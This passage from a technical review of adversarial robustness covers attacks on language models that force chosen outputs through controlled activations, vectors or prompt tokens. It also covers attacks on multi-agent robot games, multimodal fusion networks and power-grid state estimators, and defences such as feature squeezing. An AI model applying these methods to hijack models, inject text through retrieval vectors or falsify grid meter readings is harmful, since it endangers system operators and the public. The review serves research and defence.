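The measured κ of 128 is about 6% of the ceiling. Fort expresses the shortfall as an "attack resistance" χ, the number of input bits the attacker must control for each output bit they determine:

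κ = dp / (χ × log₂ V).

For Pythia-1.4B, the 128 tokens amount to about 2,005 bits, and 32,768 / 2,005 gives a χ of about 16.

The value of χ depends on the number format. If the same model stored its activations with 32 bits per number, χ would double to about 33, but the attacker could control hardly any more text, because the extra bits only add very fine distinctions between vectors. Fort recognises that models probably don't use all 16 bits. The ratio d/κ doesn't depend on the format, because it counts dimensions instead of bits. On Pythia-1.4B, the attacker needs 16 dimensions for each output token. This is nearly equal to χ only because an activation number and an output token both happen to have about 16 bits.

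### Results for eight models

If χ were the same for every model, κ would be proportional to d. Fort measured χ and κ for eight models, including two from Microsoft's Phi series and one trained on simple stories.

| Model | Dimensions per token (d) | Output tokens per vector (κ) | Dimensions per output token | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 | 22 |
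| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 | 27 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28 | 29 |

Fort calls the attack resistance, χ, "remarkably constant", at about 16 to 25. That range fits the Pythia models fairly well, but χ ranges from 15 to 49 across all eight models. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have activations of the same width, yet an attacker can dictate three times as much text on Pythia-1.4B. Within the Pythia family, the largest model has a lower κ than the second largest. The width of a model's activations is therefore only a rough guide to κ.

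The search may account for some of the differences. It stops after 300 adjustments, so each κ is a lower bound, which may be looser for some models than for others.

### What the lack of a distortion budget means

Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbations and left size-limited attacks to future work. The law therefore describes how much text an attacker can dictate if they can set the controlled numbers freely. It doesn't show that small changes to activations have large effects, and it has no counterpart to the trade-off between k and ε found in image classifiers. In this respect the experiment resembles a few-pixel attack, in which the attacker can set a few values to whatever they like.

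This matters for Fort's proposed explanation that models are vulnerable because the attacker controls more dimensions than the output has. Each possible output occupies a region of the attacker's space. If there are fewer outputs than dimensions, all the regions can meet near a typical input, so a short step reaches any of them, but with vastly more outputs than dimensions, most regions must lie farther away. Testing this would require measuring the distance to the nearest perturbation for each target. Fort measured only whether the search could find one at any distance, and we would expect text length to grow in proportion to k in any system that converts input bits into output bits at a steady rate.

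It is also unclear who could carry out such an attack. Most users can submit only tokens. Fort points to retrieval systems that add encoded documents to a model's input as vectors, and to models that insert images in the same way. An attacker who controls the retrieval system could set these vectors directly, but one who supplies an image controls only its pixels, and the image encoder may not be able to produce every vector the attack needs.

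### Replacing tokens instead of activations

An attacker who can choose only tokens has far fewer options than one who can set activations. On Pythia-70M, choosing one token provides 15.6 bits of control, while setting its activation vector provides 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, about 525 times as many. (Fort's paper gives the number of possible settings of this vector as 2^2048, but the correct number is 2^8192, which its predictions also use.) If each output bit requires the same number of input bits either way, the token attacker's multiplier should be 24.2/525, or about 0.046 output tokens per substituted token.

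To test this prediction, Fort took random inputs of 40 tokens and replaced the first a tokens, one at a time. At each position, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the one that made the target most likely. Forcing one target token half the time took 11.7 substitutions, forcing two took 16.7, and forcing four took 33.4. The corresponding multipliers are 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120, which average about 0.11. Fort reports 0.12, from a weighted average that seems to favour the less precise estimates.

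The bit count is too low by a factor of 2.3, or 2.6 with Fort's average. The paper's table also gives a factor of 2.6 between the two attacks, although its introduction describes them as within "a factor of 2" of each other. Only the result for a single target token is that close. A better search would probably widen the gap, since this one never returned to a token after choosing it.

The prediction still gives roughly the right scale. An attacker who controls activations instead of tokens has 525 times as many bits and can dictate text about 220 times as long. Fort suggests that tokens work better per bit because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. Unused precision would explain the gap equally well. If only six or seven of the 16 bits in each activation value affected the output, the two attacks would need the same number of input bits per output bit. Nobody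 has measured how many of the 16 bits affect the output, so a gap of this size neither confirms nor refutes the idea that the number of input bits determines how much text an attacker can dictate.

### Outputs within reach of a short prompt

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied token control on larger models. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the engineering field concerned with steering systems. An output is in this set if some prompt up to a set length, placed before a fixed text, makes it the model's top choice. They took fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, searched automatically for prompts of up to ten tokens, and tried to control only the next token.

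The results depended strongly on the target:

- The token that actually came next in the article was reachable more than 97% of the time on all three models, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.
- The 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time.
- Tokens drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, were reachable 46% of the time on Falcon-7B.

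The last result is the most comparable to Fort's, since both studies used targets from the entire vocabulary. Ten prompt tokens forced the target on Falcon-7B 46% of the time, and reaching 50% on Pythia-70M took 11.7 substitutions. Falcon-7B is about 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, and the studies used different search methods and kinds of text, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that making a model larger doesn't by itself make arbitrary tokens much easier to force.

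Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts and only 65,536 possible next tokens. The number of available prompts therefore did not limit the attack. Either most prompts lead to the same few likely outputs, or the search missed prompts that would have worked. Because the search may have missed some, Bhargava and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds.

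Likely targets were easier to force overall. But among the evenly drawn tokens that the search could force, low-ranked ones needed about as many prompt tokens as high-ranked ones. Four or fewer prompt tokens were sometimes enough to make one of the model's least likely tokens its top choice.

### A limit for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what a controlled tokens can do, although it covers only a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer gives every token in the input a positive score and outputs an average of vectors computed from them, weighted by score. Suppose the attacker wants a particular output vector at one of the fixed tokens. The proof compares what the attacker can add with what they have to cancel:

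1. If the attacker's vectors have a limited length, each controlled token can have a score of at most some number c, and the vector it contributes can have a length of at most some number v.
2. Let g be the total score of the fixed tokens. The controlled tokens then have at most a share ac/(g + ac) of the weight, so together they add a vector of length at most v × ac/(g + ac).
3. Without the attacker, the layer would output some vector y. Let y⊥ be the part of y at right angles to the desired output. The attack shrinks this part to no less than g/(g + ac) of its length, and the attacker's contribution has to cancel what remains.
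4. Comparing the two lengths, the factor g + ac drops out. The desired output is unreachable if the length of y⊥ exceeds a × cv/g.

For example, if g is 100, c is 10 and v is 1, each controlled token can cancel a length of at most 0.1. If y⊥ has a length of 0.5, the attacker needs at least five tokens.

The limit grows in proportion to a because each controlled token has its own limit and the contributions add up. An attack on a linear score grows in proportion to k under an ℓ∞ budget for much the same reason. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) likewise represents a longer injected prompt as a stronger push on the model's output.

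The theorem rules out some outputs, but the others may still be unreachable. Its limit does not apply to the text a full model writes, because the model has many attention layers with other computations between them. The formula also depends heavily on the length of the attacker's vectors, because c grows exponentially with that length. Longer fixed texts usually increase g, which should make each controlled token less effective. Fort's attack lost only two thirds of its strength over 2,000 tokens, but the theorem did not constrain it because its vectors had no length limit.

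### How much text one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same experiment as Fort on newer models to study text compression. They placed one adjustable vector before a text and optimised it for up to 5,000 steps, until the unchanged model reproduced the text from that vector alone. They required 99% of the tokens to be correct, a much stricter standard than Fort's. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector of 4,096 numbers was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

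Counting tokens overstates how much the vector contributes to the book text, because the model can predict many of those tokens from the ones before. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also counted bits. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, since 2³ is 8, and a token with a probability of 1 carries none. The sum over all tokens is the amount of information in the text that the model can't predict. The vector's capacity is the amount by which it reduces this sum.

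In most tests, the vector's capacity was roughly fixed. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was about 2,100 bits on book text. If a text carried fewer bits than that, the model reproduced it perfectly. If it carried more, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 2,100 bits, so a 5,000-bit text still had about 2,900 bits left to guess.

Their results also support the linear law beyond the range of a that Fort tested. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16 vectors, 14 times as many. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, close to the longest input it can process.

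### Does each dimension control the same number of bits?

Dividing the capacity by the number of dimensions gives the bits that each dimension controls. The table lists this number for eight of the 14 models that Kuratov and colleagues tested. Unlike the others, Mamba has an architecture without attention.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens, book text | Tokens, random words | Bits per dimension, book text | Bits per dimension, random words |
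|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 72 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 141 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 288 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

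For the Llama models and OLMo, adjusting for predictability almost removes the difference between book text and random words. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector holds twice as many tokens of book text as of random words, but nearly the same number of bits. An attacker on such a model can therefore dictate a much longer text if the model assigns it a high probability, and a single value of κ can't describe both kinds of text.

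In Kuratov and colleagues' figures, the capacity for book text was within about 7% of the capacity for random words on five of the 14 models. On the other nine, which include every Pythia and Mamba model, it was only 67–79% as large. Kuratov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that capacity doesn't depend on the kind of text, with an exception only for random words on Pythia. In Fort's preliminary tests, using natural text made little difference to the number of tokens, which fits the small gaps between the two token columns for the larger Pythia models.

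The gap is wider when the model has to produce the whole text at once. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) used two adjustable vectors, one at the start and the other repeated at every later position, and read all the output tokens from a single pass through the model. With these two vectors, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text or 512 tokens of random words, but when a single vector was repeated at every position, the method failed even on texts of two tokens.

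In this setting, text that the model had generated was no easier to dictate than other natural text, although it is the most predictable kind. On Llama-3.2-1B, the two vectors could produce 256 tokens of random words or 362 tokens of book text, but the book text carried only 64% as much information. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that, for natural text, ordinary generation typically reproduced about twice as much information as a single pass. This is probably because in ordinary generation each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can predict some tokens from earlier ones. In a single pass, the attacker's vectors have to determine those tokens too.

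The number of bits each dimension controls varies across models, from 0.29 to 1.19 on book text and from 0.40 to 1.11 on random words. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same width, but each dimension controls 2.7 times as many bits of book text on the Llama model. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of a model's training, and the newer models in their comparison generally have higher figures. If that pattern holds, an attacker who controls a given number of dimensions can dictate more of a better-trained model's output.

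The two studies also have different results for individual models. For the four Pythia models that both tested, Fort's multipliers imply 0.64 to 1.07 bits per dimension, compared with 0.40 to 0.65 for random words in the later study. Fort's less strict criterion for success could explain much of the difference. The order of the models differs too, with Pythia-160M having the most bits per dimension in one study and Pythia-410M in the other.

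Even the highest of these figures is far below the 16 bits the models use to store each number. One reason is that many different vectors produce the same text. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from new random starting points, they found vectors that reproduced the same text but were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. This redundancy reduces the number of different texts that the available vectors can produce.

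## What happens when an attacker controls only part of what a system observes?

Many systems combine input from several sources. A robot may sense its own joints while watching an opponent, and a car may have both a camera and a laser scanner. An attacker who takes over one source controls only a fixed block of the input. The random-subspace law predicts the effect of such attacks poorly, because designers include each source for the information it carries. The damage depends on how heavily the system relies on the compromised source and whether the other sources provide enough information to reveal the attack.

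### Attacking through an opponent's body

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who can influence a victim's input only by acting in the same world. In its two-player games between simulated robots, the attacker controls one robot and the victim, a neural network, controls the other. The victim receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Without physical contact, the attacker can influence only the opponent's joint positions, which are 24 numbers for a humanoid body. The attacker can't set even these freely, because joints have limits and limbs can't pass through each other.

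Other researchers had already trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million time steps through self-play, in which a network learns by playing against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) for 20 million steps. They used four games:

- Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between humanoids, with the attacker as goalkeeper.
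- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and the attacker tries to block it.
- In Sumo Humans, a humanoid wins by staying up after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same rules, but the robots have four legs.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

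In Sumo Humans, an attacker that lies down loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It beat three separately trained victims 88%, 62% and 45% of the time. Normal opponents did better against the second and third victims.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

Gleave and colleagues checked that the attack worked through the victim's observations by replacing the opponent's joint positions in the victim's input with fixed, typical values. They changed nothing else about the victim. The table shows how often the opponent won the game You Shall Not Pass.

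| Opponent | Victim sees the opponent | Victim can't see the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained attacker | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the 24 numbers helps the victim against a normal opponent but makes it play very badly against the attacker. A perfectly rational player would never do worse with more information, because it could ignore whatever didn't help.

Attacks on teams of cooperating agents show why this test is useful. In one attack, the attacker takes over a team member and uses it to mislead the others. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the team may fail simply because it has lost a member. In its experiments, making one agent act at random was enough to sharply raise the failure rate.

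Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new opponent that won at least as often as the first had, but by tripping the runner. Retraining may therefore have made the runner harder to confuse through its observations but left it open to physical interference.

### Is the number of observed dimensions the cause?

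Gleave and colleagues predicted that a victim would be more vulnerable if the attacker controlled more of the numbers the victim observes. They compared the two sumo games, in which the victim sees 24 joint positions for a humanoid opponent and 15 for an ant. As predicted, the attacker won far less often as an ant.

The comparison between ants and humanoids is weak evidence, because the bodies differ in other ways. In an interview with Filan (2020), Gleave said that ants have four legs and a low centre of mass, so they stay up under constant joint forces, while a humanoid has to keep balancing. A confused ant may therefore be less likely to fall. Filan suggested testing an ant attacker against a humanoid victim, which would separate stability from dimension, but the existing victims had not been trained for that match. Win rates also ranged from 45% to 88% across the three humanoid victims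 with the same 24 dimensions, so differences between individual networks are large too.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, attacked victims in the same four games with a stronger method. They trained a second network to imitate the victim and gave the attacker that network's predictions of the victim's next move. The table gives results over 1,000 games, and the remaining games were draws.

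| Game | Normal opponent wins | Attacker wins | Victim beats normal opponent | Victim beats attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 89% | 71% | 10% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 67% | 62% | 33% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 72% | 93% | 13% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 3% | 44% | 20% |

The attack on ants failed completely when judged by the attacker's wins, but the victim's wins fell by more than half because most games ended in draws. Bui and colleagues explain that an ant victim can easily force a draw by dropping to the ground without touching its opponent. The smaller body therefore seems safer partly because of how the game counts a fall.

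Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran a cleaner test by adding observed dimensions to a game without changing its physics. In Simple Push, two agents move on a plane with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target, and the aggressor has to work it out. Czempin and Gleave let each agent send one of 50 meaningless tokens to the other at every step. The token appears in the receiver's input as 50 extra numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. It affects neither movement nor reward, so an ideal player would ignore it. The attack failed in the original game but succeeded when this channel was added.

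In tests with other channel sizes, the attack failed with 10 tokens and worked with 50 or 100, so it starts working somewhere between 10 and 50. This supports the link between dimension and vulnerability better than the sumo comparison does, although the test was small. Each channel size needed newly trained victims, and training became less stable as the channel grew. The attacker also sends only one token at a time, so 50 extra dimensions give it only 50 choices per step.

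Other results from the same paper are evidence against a fixed minimum number of dimensions for a successful attack. In Laser Tag, a simple grid game with far fewer dimensions than the robot games, attackers outperformed some victims but not others. In Simple Push with the 50-token channel, training the victim against two opponents instead of one made it much more robust. The extra dimensions apparently helped the attacker only because the victim had trained against too few ways of using them.

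Gleave told Filan in 2020 that his group had not yet attacked a truly state-of-the-art player such as the Go program AlphaGo. According to *SUB-PLAY* (2024), attackers trained against AlphaGo-style programs have since won over 77% of their games, but they lose to ordinary Go enthusiasts.

### One hostile source among three

A system with several sensors should keep working if one fails. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether it also keeps working when an attacker controls one. They built networks with three input sources for each of three tasks: recognising actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects from a car, and judging whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive or negative. A separate network turns each source into a list of features, and a fusion network combines the three lists.

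The attacker changed one source at a time, using ten steps of PGD. Image values could change by at most 8/256 in the kitchen and review tasks and 16/256 in the driving task. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence. The "source left out" column gives the score of a network trained on only the other two sources, which is the score a perfect defence could get by ignoring the attacked source. The score is average precision for the driving task, which combines missed detections and false alarms, and accuracy for the other tasks.

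| Task | Source attacked | Standard fusion | Robust fusion | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | none | 30.2 | 31.4 | – |
| | images | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | motion | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | sound | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| Cars | none | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| | camera | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | laser depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews | none | 79.8 | 82.0 | – |
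| | sound | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | video | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | text | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

With standard fusion, attacking one source reduced accuracy on the kitchen task to zero, and changing one word per sentence reduced the review classifier's accuracy to below the 50% expected from guessing. On the kitchen and driving tasks, the network with three sources did not do significantly better than a network with only the attacked source. Attacks also worked when the attacker did not know how the network combined its sources or what the other two contained.

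Yang and colleagues' defence adds a network that compares the three lists of features and estimates four probabilities: one for each source that it is inconsistent with the other two, and one that all three are clean. The fusion layer has four matching branches, three that each leave out a different source and one that uses all three. The output is the average of the branches, weighted by the four probabilities. They trained these parts on attacks aimed at the defended model and left the feature networks unchanged, so accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

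The defence recovered most of the performance it could, and it did best where the information in the sources overlapped most. In the driving task, all three sources describe the positions of the same objects, and the added network identified the attacked source 94–98% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In kitchen videos, where sound and motion often carry different information, it identified the attacked source 73–89% of the time.

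These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The attacker knew the defended model completely but ran only ten steps of PGD, and a longer search might do more damage. The separation between sources in the driving task is also partly artificial, because stereo depth is computed from camera views. Someone who compromised a real car's cameras could control two of the three sources.

The patch attack on a robot controller in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) was a single-source attack too, because it changed only the camera image. The controller also receives written instructions, but an instruction to pick up a cup does not specify where the cup is, so the text could not make up for the altered image.

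### Why a small part of the input can outweigh the rest

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can shift a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs they control. Suppose a model gives each of a camera's 150,528 values a weight of 0.00001 and a single speed reading a weight of 2, with all inputs on the same scale. Controlling the entire camera image lets the attacker shift the score by about 1.5ε, while controlling only the speed reading lets them shift it by 2ε.

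Neural networks can easily learn such weights. When a separate network turns each source into features, the fusion layer doesn't necessarily give more weight to the source with the most raw values, so a single word can affect the output as much as thousands of pixels.

Averaging the three sources' scores gives little protection, because the hostile source can contribute an extreme value. Taking the median would limit the damage, much as truncated classifiers do by discarding extreme terms.

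In the game Simple Push, the same channel was more useful to an attacker when the victim needed information from the other player. When the attacker played the defender, it achieved almost twice the normal score after as much training as the victim had received. When it played the aggressor, it needed about 20 million steps just to match the normal score, and gained little after that. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the roles differ because the aggressor has to watch the defender to learn which landmark is the target, whereas the defender already knows.

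### Exact thresholds for compromised meters

For linear systems, simple algebra gives the number of sources an attacker needs. The standard example is a power grid. Its control centre can't measure every quantity it needs, so it estimates them from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, use the model

z = Hx + e.

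Here z is the list of n meter readings, x is the list of s unknown quantities, e is the measurement error, and H is a known table of numbers describing how each reading depends on the unknowns. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It then calculates the readings that x̂ implies, Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the ℓ2 distance between z and Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

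An attacker who knows H can avoid triggering the alarm by adding Hc to the readings, where c is any error they want to introduce into the estimate. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the expected readings become Hx̂ + Hc. The actual and expected readings both shift by Hc, so the distance between them doesn't change, however large c is.

The attacker can alter only the k meters they hold, so Hc must be zero at the other n − k. Each of those untouched meters gives one equation for the s entries of c. If there are fewer than s equations, some nonzero c satisfies them all. An attacker who holds at least n − s + 1 meters can therefore always introduce an undetectable error. Liu and colleagues first published this result in 2009.

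In an example with two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, five meters measure x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. If the true values are 3 and 1 and the meters have no error, the readings are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5. The threshold is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 meters. An attacker who controls every meter except the second can change the readings to 4, 1, 5, 3 and 6, which fit x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1 exactly.

With only three meters, the attacker can't do this. Any two honest meters in this arrangement determine both unknowns, so a false state always conflicts with at least one of them. But a conflict does not reveal which meters are false:

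| Meters altered | Readings | Fit with the true state (3, 1) | Fit with the false state (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 | 5 meters | 1 meter |
| First | 4, 1, 4, 2, 5 | 4 | 2 |
| First and third | 4, 1, 5, 2, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| First, third and fourth | 4, 1, 5, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| All but the second | 4, 1, 5, 3, 6 | 1 | 5 |

The control centre can correct for one false meter by choosing the state that fits the most readings. Two false meters can produce a tie between the true state and a false one. With three, the false state fits more readings than the true one, and the fifth meter looks faulty even though it is accurate.

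Controlling n − s + 1 meters is enough for any arrangement of meters, but in many arrangements far fewer are enough. If only one meter depends on x₂, an attacker who controls it can change the estimate of x₂ at will. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 nodes, about 300 unknowns and 1,122 meters. The formula guarantees success only if the attacker controls at least about 820 meters, but in most cases ten were enough to set the estimate of one chosen unknown to a chosen false value. Each unknown in a grid affects only the meters near it, so the attacker doesn't need to change the distant ones.

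These attacks are difficult because the attacker must have access to protected meters and know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which power companies guard. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids. However, the alarm has to tolerate ordinary measurement error, so an attacker who controls too few meters for a perfect attack can still introduce smaller errors that stay below the alarm threshold.

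### Why recovery fails at half the sensors

Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the true values despite it. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied recovery in linear systems that change over time. Recovery is impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors. Suppose two of four sensors show a tank's water level as 10 and the other two show 20. If the attacker could control either pair, the readings fit both levels equally well. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the attacker can make the false readings change as a real tank's would.

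How close a system comes to this limit depends on its redundancy, the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to determine the unknowns. In the five-meter example, any two readings are enough, so three are redundant. In general, if any s of the n meters determine all the unknowns, the control centre can detect up to n − s false meters and correct up to half that number, rounded down. Each additional meter therefore lets it detect one more false meter, but correcting one more requires two additional meters.

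Repeated readings can add redundancy without new sensors. Suppose five sensors measure a car's position, and the system must determine both position and speed. One reading from each sensor gives no information about speed, but two successive readings from any single sensor determine both. Since each sensor is then sufficient by itself, the system can tolerate two false sensors out of five, the most that the limit of one half allows. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the analysis to attackers who also tamper with the commands sent to the system, and derives the exact conditions under which recovery remains possible.

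The same reasoning explains why Yang and colleagues used three sources. One hostile source in three is less than half, so recovery is possible if the other two carry enough information. They nearly do for detecting cars, where leaving out the camera lowers the score by about three points, but not for kitchen actions, where leaving out the images reduces accuracy by more than a quarter. In a car with only a camera and a radar, one hostile source leaves no honest majority. If the two disagree and either could be false, the defender can't tell from the disagreement alone which one to trust, and so needs some other constraint, such as a limit on how far the attacker can change each reading.

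## Can a defender gain by reducing the dimensions an attacker controls?

If a defender secures a sensor against tampering, the attacker no longer controls its readings, but the model can still use them. The defender can also make the model use less of its input, for example by blurring images or rounding their colours, in which case the attacker still controls everything the model uses. Both measures reduce the number of useful dimensions the attacker controls, but they can have opposite effects.

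The earlier linear score has 10,000 weights of size 0.01. The table shows the smallest change that reverses its decision on an input with a margin of 1, to which every coordinate contributes equally.

| Defence | ℓ2 change needed | ℓ∞ change needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| Attacker loses access to 9,900 coordinates | 10 | 1 |
| Model ignores 9,900 coordinates | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the defender protects 9,900 of the 10,000 coordinates, the margin stays at 1 and the attacker can change only 100 coordinates, each with a small weight. If the model instead ignores those 9,900 coordinates, the attacker is still limited to 100, but the margin falls by 99%. The attack then needs the same ℓ∞ budget as an attack on all 10,000 coordinates of the original model, and only a tenth of the ℓ2 budget.

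A defender gains most by denying access to the inputs with the largest weights. In the earlier example with 100 large weights and 9,900 small ones, protecting the 100 inputs with large weights cuts the largest ℓ2 effect by 30%, compared with about 0.5% for 100 inputs chosen at random. In a power grid, protecting enough meters to determine every unknown rules out undetectable errors.

Ignoring inputs helps a defender only if those inputs add more to the attacker's power than to the margin. In the game You Shall Not Pass, for example, a runner that couldn't see its opponent defeated the trained attacker but lost to normal opponents far more often than one that could.

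### Rounding, blurring and JPEG

Xu, Evans and Qi (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017) argued that input spaces are often larger than the task requires, which gives attackers more ways to construct adversarial inputs. They tested two main ways of simplifying an image before the network sees it. The first rounds each colour value to fewer levels. With one bit per pixel, every value becomes either 0 or 1, so raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect. The second, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated extreme values. Rounding is suited to defending against attacks that change many pixels slightly, and the filter to defending against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

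The table gives the share of images that the network labelled correctly, first without and then with each method. The figures for attacked images are averages over nine to eleven attacks, none of which was adapted to the defence.

| Images | Method | Attacked images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 bit per pixel | 13.0% → 62.7% | 99.43% → 99.33% |
| Digits | 3 × 3 median | 13.0% → 55.3% | 99.43% → 98.95% |
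| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits per colour | 2.3% → 44.8% | 94.84% → 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 median | 2.3% → 77.3% | 94.84% → 89.29% |
| ImageNet | 4 bits per colour | 2.8% → 52.1% | 69.70% → 68.00% |
| ImageNet | 2 × 2 median | 2.8% → 68.1% | 69.70% → 65.40% |

Xu and colleagues did not recommend relying on either method alone. They built a detector that runs the network on the original image and several simplified versions, and raises an alarm if the predictions differ too much. It caught 98% of successful attacks on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It raised false alarms on 4%, 5% and 8% of unaltered images, respectively.

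JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of waves instead of pixel values, and does so more coarsely for fine waves than for broad ones. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues in which very strong compression (quality 10 out of 100) undid at most 30% of successful one-step attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The experiment did not measure the accuracy lost on unaltered images. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested defenses on food photographs, the most robust network at every image size used adversarial training, not JPEG compression or denoising.

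### Keeping only the main directions of variation

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues projected inputs onto the principal components of the training data, the directions in which the data vary most, and trained the classifier on the result. They reasoned that a classifier needs a large weight to use a direction in which the data hardly vary, and that an attacker can exploit that weight.

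Suppose an input has a value of 1 along a direction of large variation and 0.1 along a direction of small variation. A classifier that counts both values equally can give them weights of 1 and 10. The score is then 2, the gradient has a length of about 10, and an ℓ2 change of 0.2 reverses the decision. Without the second direction, the score and the weight are both 1, so the attacker needs a change of 1, five times as much. However, the classifier must then decide from one value instead of two.

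Reducing the input of a linear classifier for handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 80 components made it harder to fool. The ℓ2 budget needed to fool it on half the digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95, even against an attacker who knew about the defence, while its accuracy fell from 91.52% to 90.64%. At a budget of 0.5, attacks succeeded 99% of the time without the defence. With the defence, they succeeded 20% of the time if the attacker knew about it and 2% if the attacker did not.

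The gains were smaller for other classifiers and data:

- For a small fully connected network on digits, keeping 40 components raised the budget for 90% success from 1.5 to 2.16, or 1.4 times. Accuracy fell from 97.47% to 96.71%.
- For a linear classifier of smartphone motion data, keeping 70 of 561 dimensions also raised the budget by a factor of about 1.4. Accuracy fell from 96.67% to 94.37%.
- For a convolutional network, Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal benefit, probably because the projection destroys the local structure that such networks use.

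By the random-subspace law, an attacker who controls only 40 random directions of a digit needs 4.4 times as much ℓ2 distortion as one with full control. Compressing the digit to 40 components raised the distortion needed to attack the fully connected network by a factor of only 1.4.

### When the attacker knows about the compression

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, adapted an attack to each of Xu and colleagues' methods. They treated the median filter as part of the network and followed the gradient through both. Rounding is harder to attack this way because its slope is zero almost everywhere. For rounding, they ran the usual search from several random starting points, checked at every step whether the rounded image fooled the network, and kept the smallest change that did.

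These attacks succeeded on 99–100% of images. The table shows the average ℓ2 change they needed.

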